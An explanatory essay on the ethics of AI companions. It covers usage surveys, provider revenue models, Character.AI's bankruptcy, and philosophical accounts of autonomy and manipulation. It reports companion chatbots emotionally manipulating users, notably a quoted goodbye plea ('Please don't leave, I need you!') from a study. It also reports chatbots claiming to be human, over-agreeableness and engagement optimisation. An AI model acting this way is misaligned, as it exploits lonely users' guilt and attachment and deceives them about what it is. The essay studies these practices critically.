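# Autonomy and Manipulation in the Ethics of AI Companions

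## What AI companions are and what the dispute is about

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person turns to for an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. They give the chatbot a name, a face and a personality, let it draw on earlier conversations, and market it as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. Other people form similar relationships with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which they may have first used for help with work. Both kinds of chatbot usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation.

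Millions of adults now use chatbots as companions, and people who write about the ethics of this disagree over where to start. Some hold that if an adult knows what the product is and wants it, there is little left to judge. Others want to know how the product influences her and shapes what she wants. They are suspicious partly because the provider, the company that runs the companion and can change or withdraw it, often has a financial interest in how attached she becomes.

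### The products

In *All too human?*, the Cambridge philosopher Shevlin gives the early example of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966, and to which students confided quite personal things. Shevlin separates products that companies market for companionship from what he calls indirect use, where people go to a tutor, a therapy bot or a general assistant and end up relying on it for company. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) has a narrower definition that covers only personas "designed to simulate meaningful social relationships". The difference matters because a rule written for companion apps may miss a good deal of the companionship people get from other AI products.

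Replika is the best-known product that gives each user one companion. The user designs the companion's appearance and personality, then keeps up a friendly or romantic relationship with it. Character.AI, founded by the former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, instead lets users pick from a huge number of characters, including film heroes, celebrities and historical figures, or write their own. Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie work the same way. The Chinese AI developer MiniMax owns Talkie and its sister app Xingye.

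The products vary in how plainly they present themselves as software. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked several of them whether they were human, and published the replies in *The Ticker Tape*. The chatbot Pi answered that it was an AI. On a service called Nastia, one chatbot described itself as "not quite human" and another as "fully flesh and blood". Character.AI's Oscar Wilde also said he was human, but a user who has picked Oscar Wilde from a menu presumably knows he is a chatbot. The same claim can therefore be a lie in one setting and part of a game in another, though a handful of chats cannot show how often chatbots claim to be human.

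### Who uses them, and for what

The number of AI companion users depends heavily on what counts as use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts it at 27% of American adults who use the internet. The center surveyed 4,031 adults in May 2026, of whom 1,000 qualified as companion users (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methodology). To qualify, they had to have used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment.

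That test is broad. Of those who passed it, 66% had used a chatbot for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters and 32% to discuss their feelings. Only 20% had used one when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. This means roughly 5% of online adults go to a chatbot out of loneliness and a little over 2% for romance. Those are still millions of people, but far fewer than the 27% of online adults who passed the test.

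People in this group mostly use general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Google's Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI. The question covered any kind of use, so the answers do not show which chatbot they confided in. Online adults aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to qualify as those under 30 (38% and 36%), and the share falls off only after 50. Men were somewhat more likely to qualify than women, at 30% against 24%.

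British figures show the same spread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority used companion apps such as Replika. *One in three use AI for emotional support* (Tech World BD, 2025) reports a finding by the government's AI Security Institute that one adult in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction and one in 25 did so daily. *Four in five young people in the UK* (Electronic Specifier) reports the Autonomy Institute's finding that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI companion. That last figure includes people who have tried one only once, so the daily figure is probably a better guide to how many people have something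 like a relationship with an AI.

Most users speak well of the experience. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they felt worse. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Just under a third called their chatbot a friend. However, 35% said it agreed with them too much at times, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. One in five users had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy.

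More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness than think they help, according to the Pew Research Center report *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026). Outsiders therefore tend to worry about relationships that the people in them tend to be content with, and neither group is obviously the better judge.

### How providers earn money

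Companion providers earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. MiniMax, the company behind Talkie, names all three as sources of income for its consumer products in its Hong Kong listing document. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million for the whole company. The consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.8 million paying users. Most users pay nothing, so the provider has to show them adverts or turn them into paying customers.

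Advertising gives a provider the clearest reason to want longer use, because it can show more adverts the longer a user stays. In-app purchases give it an almost equally clear reason. Where users buy tokens to spend inside the app, longer use can cost them more, and the provider decides when in the conversation the free allowance runs out.

Subscriptions give the provider mixed incentives. The user pays a flat fee, but each message she sends adds to the provider's computing costs, so the provider earns more in a given month if she sends fewer messages. But a subscriber who stops using the companion soon cancels. The provider therefore benefits when she is attached enough to keep coming back and to not want to lose the companion, even where it gains nothing from her spending more hours on it.

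Character.AI is the only large AI companion business whose accounts are partly public, because it went bankrupt. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) examines its chief executive's sworn declaration in detail. In August 2026 the company took in about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had introduced only in mid-2025. It had about 12 million monthly users, so its revenue was about 44 cents per user that month. Active users spent an average of around 120 minutes a day on the service. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

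Two hours of use a day did not make a profitable business. Advertising probably did not make the product so absorbing either. Liu Jia (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"), recalls that people were already staying longer on Character.AI's website than on ChatGPT's in 2023, two years before the company pushed for revenue. Investors valued the company at $1 billion that spring, when it was publicising the billions of messages its users had sent, so heavy use benefited it before it carried adverts. Providers have therefore had reasons to practise engagement optimisation, which means training or designing a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. This evidence does not establish whether any given provider does so.

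Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, a US procedure that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

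On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. As of December 5, neither sale was final. The court will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close around December 31.

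The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal included 21 million user accounts, or a little over a dollar in cash per account. The new owner receives the platform and adult users' characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that none of them appeared in the form of contract the company filed in November.

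### Four terms

Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct her life by values and reasons that are her own. A woman exercises it when she thinks over a promotion and turns it down because she would rather have her evenings free, even if all her colleagues think the choice is foolish.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. A soft paternalist interferes only to make sure the choice is informed and voluntary, like a pharmacist who holds back a medicine until he is sure the customer knows it will make her drowsy. If she knows this and wants the medicine anyway, but he still refuses for her sake, he is a hard paternalist.

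Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or disregard for the person's reasons, and it is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. For example, a man who wants a loan from his sister might wait to ask until she feels guilty about missing his birthday, without lying to her or threatening her. In Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), 22% of American chatbot users said they had felt manipulated, but they may have meant quite different things by the word.

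Preference shaping means gradually changing what a person wants, on purpose or as a side effect. Someone who lives on salty ready meals for a year may then find home cooking bland, even if the manufacturer never planned it. The change can also be for the better, as when piano lessons make a child want to practise.

### The dispute

Ruth, an invented user, is 46, lives alone, and talks to an AI companion for two hours every night, which is the average Character.AI gives for its active users. She says she is happy with it. It matters that Ruth is an adult, because hardly anyone objects in principle to protecting children from their own choices. Character.AI began barring users under 18 from open-ended chats in October 2025.

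One side of the dispute, the choice view, holds that an adult's informed and voluntary choice of a companion should settle whether it is permissible for her. Someone who holds this view will want to know whether Ruth understands that she is talking to software, what it costs, and what the provider does with her messages, and whether she could stop. If the answers are satisfactory, the matter is closed, even if her sister finds it sad. Ruth's happiness helps her case but isn't strictly necessary, because people are free to take up things that make them miserable.

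People on the other side, who hold the manipulation view, judge a companion first by the means it uses to influence its user. Suppose Ruth began with twenty minutes before bed. Whenever she tried to say goodnight, the companion's replies turned plaintive, and if she skipped an evening, it sent a message saying it had missed her. People who hold this view would object to those messages whether or not Ruth minds them.

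Without those messages, the companion is simply patient, interested and agreeable every night, and after a year Ruth finds her friends hard work. Nobody has tricked her, but people who hold the preference-shaping view would still want to examine that year, because they judge a companion by how it changes what its user wants. They will also be slower to believe her when she says she is happy, because the product has already changed her. That suspicion is reasonable up to a point, but marriages and universities also change what people want, and nobody discounts a contented wife's testimony for that reason alone. Much may depend on whether Ruth would endorse the attachment on reflection if she saw clearly how it came about.

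The arguments for freedom and for protection overlap. Many people who condemn manipulation do so because it damages autonomy, which defenders of choice also want to protect. Defenders of choice, in turn, require that the choice be informed and voluntary. If a plaintive message kept Ruth up until midnight, they have some reason to doubt that she stayed voluntarily. The dispute is therefore partly about what respecting her autonomy requires. It may be enough to leave her decisions alone, or it may also be necessary to stop companies from influencing those decisions in ways that bypass her reasons.

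Judging the provider is also separate from judging Ruth. Someone can consistently think that she may talk to whatever she likes for as long as she likes, and that the company wronged her with those notifications. Making the company switch them off would not obviously be paternalistic towards her, unless she was paying partly to be missed.

The disagreement is hardest to resolve in the second version of the story, where Ruth is well informed, nobody has deceived or pressured her, and she could leave but doesn't want to. A defender of choice will say that she is a grown woman with an absorbing hobby. A critic will answer that the company helped make her want the companion and charges her for it every month.

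## The case from individual choice

Someone who calls Ruth a grown woman with an absorbing hobby is relying on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Adults may run their intimate lives as they see fit.
2. Choosing an AI companion is a choice about one's intimate life.
3. The choice harms nobody else in a way that justifies interference.
4. Therefore other people should neither forbid it nor treat it as a defect.

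The conclusion is that choices like Ruth's deserve tolerance and also a kind of respect, and these need different support. The law might have no right to interfere with Ruth's evenings even if her sister is right that they are a sad waste. To show that her sister is wrong, a defender of choice has to say something in favour of the relationship, or at least of Ruth's judgement about it.

### Liberty and voluntary choice

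The argument for tolerance comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." His reasons were partly practical. Ruth knows more about her own evenings than any legislator does, and she has more at stake in them. Mill thought that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He also wanted people to try "experiments of living", because they can't discover which ways of life are worth having if everyone copies the neighbours, and spending two hours a night with a chatbot is one such experiment.

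Mill's argument requires others to tolerate Ruth's choice, but not to admire it. On his view, her sister may argue with her, plead with her and think her taste poor, but may not try to compel her.

Mill's principle covers only choices a person really makes. He gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, the passer-by must let him go, whereas a hard paternalist would still stop him.

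Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, built a theory on this distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Ignorance, pressure, drink and mental illness all make a choice less voluntary, but Feinberg did not require choices to be fully voluntary, which hardly any are. The more dangerous a choice is, and the harder it is to undo, the more voluntary it must be before other people have to respect it. By this measure, Ruth's choice to try a companion for a week need not be very voluntary, but a choice to give up her flat and spend the savings on one would have to be much more so.

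### Desires of one's own

Ruth could know all the facts and still wonder whether she really wants what she keeps doing. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to tell, based on the desires people have about their own desires. An unwilling drug addict hates his craving and does not want to act on it. A willing addict craves the drug just as badly and is glad that he does. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict had made the desire his own, even though he could not have resisted it. If he was right, Ruth's attachment can be her own even if it is strong and hard to break off, as long as she endorses it, meaning that she approves of it when she reflects on it.

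Critics of Frankfurt ask why a desire about a desire should represent a person more authoritatively than the original desire, since upbringing or advertising may have produced both. Gerald Dworkin partly answers them in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He too understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. But he also required what he called procedural independence, which means that the reflection must itself be free of influences, such as manipulation or hypnosis, that subvert a person's critical faculties.

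This condition matters a great deal for companions. How Ruth came to approve of her attachment is irrelevant for Frankfurt, but Dworkin would give her approval little weight if the companion had spent a year telling her that her friends did not understand her. A defender of choice who relies on endorsement must decide between the two accounts. Dworkin's is more plausible, but it requires the defender to examine how the product works.

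### Friendship with a machine

A person can endorse something worthless, and many philosophers regard friendship with a chatbot as fake. Their objection usually starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility and of pleasure from friendships of virtue, in which two people share values and improve each other. The legal philosopher John Danaher set out the objection in a 2017 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, before arguing against it. On this account, virtue friends share interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and meet in varied circumstances. Objectors say a robot has no inner life, so it has no interests to share and its show of affection is deceptive.

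Danaher made two replies. The ambitious one is that we can't directly observe a human friend's thoughts and feelings either. We judge people by what they say and do, so if a machine's performance became as good as a person's, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He developed this reply in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), arguing that robots can plausibly be friends of virtue. The modest reply is that lesser friendships are worth having too, as when a man enjoys years of tennis with a partner who has lied to him about what he does for a living.

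*Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, identifies a weakness in the ambitious reply. We do judge feelings by performances, but we discount a performance once we know the performer is an actor, and knowing how a chatbot works should have a similar effect. This objection doesn't undermine the modest reply, since people enjoy actors' performances even when they know they are acting.

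A looser definition of friendship makes the defence easier. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, require only that most of the interactions be rewarding and that each party have positive intentions towards the other, not that either have feelings. They point out that a stoical friend may be more use to someone in grief than an emotional one who is overwhelmed. They think that developers can program positive intentions into an AI, and they take people's willingness to pay for Replika year after year as a sign that its company is rewarding. They conclude that nobody has a moral duty to discourage these friendships, and that governments may have reason to protect them, since losing one would be a significant harm. Munn and Weijers (2025), in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, defend the same position while noting practical worries about how such friendships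 might spread.

Munn and Weijers' definition supports the industry less than it seems to. They say that a con artist who befriends his victim is not a friend, even if he feels bad about the con, because his intentions are wrong. If a provider trains a companion chiefly to keep Ruth paying, the companion starts to resemble the con artist. Her payments don't prove that she finds it rewarding, because people also keep paying to play slot machines. In *Captive friends*, a later conference abstract, Weijers (2025) adds a worry about companions that cannot leave. He thinks they can still be friends, but that a friend who must put up with anything may be bad for the user's character. He would require companions to be able to leave after giving a warning and trying to repair the relationship.

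Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that a person like Ruth cannot be a friend to her AI companion, whatever it does for her. A friend cares about the other's good for its own sake, and software has no good of its own, since nothing goes well or badly for it apart from what people want from it. This is a strong argument about the word "friend", but a defender of choice can accept it without giving up much. Lott and Hasselberger allow that people might reasonably engage with AI in other ways, such as the way they engage with a fictional character, and nobody thinks something is wrong with a woman who rereads Jane Austen every winter.

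### The reasons users give

Much of this case comes from people who have AI partners. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum of that name with more than 27,000 members. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort each one by the needs, benefits and harms it mentioned.

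| What the post mentioned | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Romantic companionship as the main need | 23.3% |
| Entertainment and fun as the main need | 15.1% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support at any hour | 11.9% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
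| Worry about manipulation by companies | 2.3% |

The model classified 25.4% of posts as describing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. Most of the rest gave no indication of the net effect.

The individual posts are more informative than the totals. A member with borderline personality disorder wrote that they read threats into everything people say, but that this stops with the companion, which leaves them more energy for human friends. Another insisted that they had a family, a job and hobbies and were not lonely at all. A retired man wrote that he could do "whatever I damn well please", which expresses Mill's principle. One member felt panic at the thought of losing a companion, acknowledged that this might be emotional dependency, and did not care. This member is very close to Frankfurt's willing addict. Another, who fits Frankfurt's description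 of the unwilling addict, described feeling ashamed and empty and never having liked doing it.

These posts show that users have reasons, some of them good, but not how common the good ones are. Favourable accounts are welcome on the forum, the sampled posts were the ones its members voted to the top, and people who gave up in disgust have mostly stopped posting. The percentages are shares of posts, not of users, and a post that doesn't mention harm doesn't establish that there was none. When the researchers had a second model classify the posts again, its results matched the first model's only moderately. Their summary describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes every post that doesn't mention a partner.

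Among the posts that explained how the relationship began, about three in five described drifting into it, typically from using ChatGPT for work or a creative project. This is awkward for the argument's second premise, because people who drift into a relationship have not obviously chosen it. A defender of choice can answer that hardly anyone decides to fall in love, and that what matters is whether a person carries on willingly once she notices. Around a quarter of all posts stated a plan to continue, and fewer than one in a hundred stated a plan to cut down or quit. The answer is fair as long as nobody was steering users into the relationship.

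### OpenAI and adult choice

Providers have also adopted the argument, most openly OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. In August 2025 it released GPT-5 and withdrew older models, including GPT-4o, to which many users were attached. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that many users complained, some saying GPT-4o had helped them through depression, and that OpenAI promised within days to bring it back. One member of the Reddit forum applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access.

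That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would generally "treat adult users like adults". According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, he added that this would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure users were getting what they really wanted. This changes the principle considerably, because a company that decides what Ruth really wants and adjusts its product accordingly may not be treating her as an adult, even though a friend who pushes back is.

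A month later, Altman (2025) gave a version of the argument closer to Mill's in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should flirt with adults who ask for it, and that OpenAI should extend freedom as far as it can without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. In October he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

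OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions concern about both society and the company's reputation. In The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the most concrete problem is the age check, which mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With some 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that could have let in about 12 million. The company's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

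This is compatible with the claim that adults may choose such things, but it shows that the claim obliges a company to do little. Ruth's freedom to want an erotic chatbot gives her no right to one from OpenAI, just as a reader's freedom doesn't oblige a bookshop to stock a particular novel. Mill worried about interference from legislators and neighbours, but for the people in one study it came mainly from the seller. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 42,000 posts and comments from the same Reddit forum, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Participants found changes to the platform, such as new restrictions and withdrawn models, more disruptive than the disapproval of friends or the public.

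### Harm to others

The third premise, that nobody else suffers in a way that would justify interference, is easy to defend against the sister's sadness. Mill saw that almost anything a person does will distress somebody, so he required more than distress to justify interference, namely the breach of a definite duty to particular people. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished just for being drunk. Similarly, a father who talks to his companion while his children go without supper wrongs them by neglecting them, and the neglect would be just as wrong if he were fishing instead.

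Partners are a harder case. One member of the Reddit forum was torn between an AI companion called Cipher and a boyfriend who had become uncomfortable. Another member's husband welcomed the AI because he liked how she had changed. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 3.1% reported better human relationships and 2.0% reported worse ones. The boyfriend may have a real grievance, especially if the couple had promised to be exclusive, but adults settle such grievances between themselves or break up over them, and most stopped being legal matters long ago.

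Mill's test works less well for harm that no single user causes. Suppose that a tenth of the lonely people in a town settle for AI companions and stop going out. Each of them has only stayed at home, yet the others now have fewer people to meet. Munn and Weijers answer that the risks of AI friendship are not unique to it, and that human friends may turn out to be riskier. This does not quite address the harm to people who never chose a companion. Still, a defender of choice can reasonably ask for evidence that the effect is large enough to matter before anyone restricts Ruth because of it.

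### Choices for want of anything better

Some people turn to a companion because they have nobody else, and it sounds odd to say they are freely following their tastes. Munn and Weijers mention people who are housebound, disfigured, painfully shy or living somewhere remote, and survivors of sexual abuse who have good reason to be wary of people. One Reddit member, who had attempted suicide after being abandoned by the last people they had confided in, used a companion to help prevent suicide and self-harm.

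A choice between few options can still be voluntary, and removing the best one leaves the person worse off, so a lack of alternatives does not by itself justify taking the companion away. But whoever supplies that option may still be doing wrong. Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving operation if the mother becomes his mistress. Feinberg thought the offer could both widen her options and coerce her. A provider that charges desperate people as much as they will pay is open to a milder version of the same objection, even if they consent.

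It also matters who removed the alternatives. Danaher considers the fear that old people will end up with only robots for company, and calls the idea that anyone will force this on them fanciful. He thinks relatives are more likely to neglect them because caring for them is unpleasant, which is hardly reassuring. If a care home cuts its staff and hands out tablets, the residents may well prefer the chatbot to silence, but their preference does not justify the care home's decision.

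### The charge of elitism

Critics of AI companions often say that users only think they want them. Defenders of individual choice suspect the critics really mean that they would not want one themselves. Sarah Skwire raised a similar objection to *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets reward sellers for exploiting people's weaknesses and so lead buyers into outcomes that no one could possibly want. She objected that experts who reason this way can call a choice manipulated simply because they dislike it.

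The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an older version of this dispute, about advertising. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom undermines anyone's autonomy, and Michael Phillips collected evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power. Their arguments apply only partly to AI companions because, unlike an advertisement, a companion can use what someone told it last night in its replies.

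Skwire's charge is fair against anyone whose only evidence of manipulation is the choice itself. One Reddit member compared picking an AI over a man to picking filet mignon over a hot dog off the ground, and a critic who calls that manipulation needs to explain why. The charge is weaker against Akerlof and Shiller's best examples, such as ruinous debt, because people in debt usually regret it themselves.

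A critic can test whether he objects to a technique or only to its purpose by imagining it used for something he approves of. Suppose Ruth's companion made her feel guilty until she telephoned her sister. If he objects to that too, his complaint is about the guilt and doesn't depend on his taste in hobbies.

### What defenders of choice concede

Defenders of choice accept that some purchases are open to criticism. Fraud is the plainest example. If the provider lies to Ruth about what it is selling, she has not agreed to what she is getting. Many would add manipulation, since medical ethicists widely hold that it undermines consent. Whether consenting to the manipulation itself would excuse it is a further question.

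Children are another exception. Mill explicitly excluded them from his principle, and Altman, in his essay, puts teenagers' safety ahead of their freedom and privacy. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI began in August 2026 to move every user it identified as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. This also burdens adults, because the company treats users as minors when it is unsure of their age. In some cases or countries it may ask for identification, which Altman admits compromises adults' privacy.

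Incapacity is harder to detect than youth. Altman has said that OpenAI does not want to encourage delusion in users who are struggling to tell reality from fiction, and few defenders of choice would disagree. But loneliness, grief and mild depression are not incapacity, and a provider that treated them that way would shut out many of the people with the best reasons to want a companion. On Feinberg's sliding scale, a depressed woman can decide for herself to chat for an hour, but someone should step in and check if she decides to stop her medication on a chatbot's advice.

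Mill made one more concession, which people who quote him against regulation tend to leave out. He was unsure how far liberty protects people who profit from others' excesses, such as publicans and the keepers of gambling houses. He opposed limiting the number of beer houses to keep drink away from working people, because that treated them as children. But he called the sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness a real evil, and thought it justified restrictions on sellers that would otherwise violate liberty. A provider that earns more as Ruth grows more attached is in much the same position as the publican.

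## The case from manipulation

Mill distrusted publicans because they profit from drunkenness. People who hold the manipulation view would first ask how a publican gets his customers to stay for another drink. They would not object to good beer and a warm room, but they would object if he cried whenever a customer got up to leave, even if the customer could afford the drink and enjoyed it.

They argue that manipulating people is wrong unless something excuses it, and that some of the messages companions send are manipulative. Whoever is responsible for those messages therefore wrongs the user, even if she is glad to have the companion. This argument implies nothing about Ruth's taste in company, so the charge of elitism mostly doesn't apply. But philosophers have tried to define manipulation since the 1970s without agreeing, and the word also covers some kinds of flirting, which hardly anyone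 wants to stop.

### A plea at bedtime

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single message. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The replies included this plea: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" They call this tactic emotional neglect, because the chatbot implies that leaving would hurt it, and it was one of the more common tactics they found.

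They then tried the plea on people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. One person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers read a sample of the conversations in which people kept typing after the plea. In about half, people answered politely, as if they did not want to offend Jessie.

Suppose Ruth writes at eleven at night that she is going to bed, and her companion sends her the plea. She knows that the companion is software, but she feels guilty anyway and stays for another forty minutes. Has anyone manipulated her?

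### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in the way she decides. The influence is hidden if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually out in the open.

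The plea is open, since Ruth can read it and see that it is meant to keep her there. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert influence. They argue that once a person knows what someone is doing to her, she can allow for it as she allows for any other influence. But Ruth stayed for forty minutes even though she knew what the plea was meant to do.

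The Delft philosopher Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks such cases refute the definition. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who is nearly thirty, has no plans for children and keeps seeing adverts for baby products. She knows why she sees them, but they still make her doubt herself. Klenk also objects that if an influence stops being manipulation once its target notices it, then whether a car salesman manipulates a customer depends on how perceptive the customer is. That shifts responsibility onto victims and encourages governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them.

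A defender of the definition could answer that the intention behind the influence is hidden, even though the influence itself is open. Ruth sees the plea but may not realize that a company keeps it because it holds people's attention. This fairly describes a user who has never thought about the business, but not a Ruth who has read all about Character.AI's finances and feels guilty anyway.

### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

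Robert Noggle, an American philosopher, offered an influential alternative in 1996. He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true and relevant, her desires should follow what she thinks she has reason to do, and her emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from the setting he himself considers ideal.

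In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill illustrates the idea with a father who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. This is manipulation because he made her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. If Janice had embezzled money and he made her feel guilty about that, it would not be manipulation, because she would deserve the guilt.

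Ruth's guilt is like Janice's guilt about Brazil. Ruth believes nothing false, but she feels as though she were abandoning someone, and as far as anyone knows there is nobody to abandon. The plea is worded as if someone needed her, and her feelings respond to this even though she doesn't believe it. On this account, the plea is manipulative in the same way as an ordinary guilt trip.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. She adds that the faulty response must be of a kind that usually goes against the person's interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. She also treats plain lying as different from manipulation. Getting someone to stay up late out of misplaced guilt still counts as manipulation under her definition.

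Werner (2024) points out in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that letting the manipulator's own standards decide what counts as manipulation has an awkward result. He imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's feelings are ideal whenever they serve Egon. On Noggle's (1996) account, Egon can never manipulate anybody. By the same reasoning, a founder who truly believed that users owe their companions loyalty could send Ruth the plea every night without manipulating her.

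Some manipulation seems to involve no trick. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count this as manipulation because it falls between persuasion and coercion. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward. Most people who describe manipulation as pressure accept that it takes other forms too.

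The plea also makes it awkward for Ruth to leave. The doctor has authority over his patient and really will be upset, whereas the companion can do nothing to Ruth and may well be just as friendly tomorrow. Most of the pressure comes from her own good manners. That pressure can still be considerable, judging by how politely people treated a chatbot they had used for only fifteen minutes.

Noggle has since tried to explain what tricks and pressure have in common. On his 2025 account, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators use both to get people to make mistakes. A trick gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads her to act against her better judgement. Ruth has made both kinds of mistake if she feels guilty for no reason and stays up when she thinks she ought to be asleep.

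The doctor's patient is harder to account for. She may sensibly decide that taking a pill is worth it for a good relationship with her doctor. She then believes nothing false and does what she thinks best, yet the doctor has still pressured her.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead of the victim's state of mind. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to use a certain method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. His act can be manipulative even if he is right about what is good for her. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" instead, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

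Ruth may have reasons to stay up, in that she may be upset or have left a story half told, but the plea does not direct her attention to any of them. If the provider keeps the plea only because it works, it is manipulative on Klenk's definition, whatever Ruth thinks of it.

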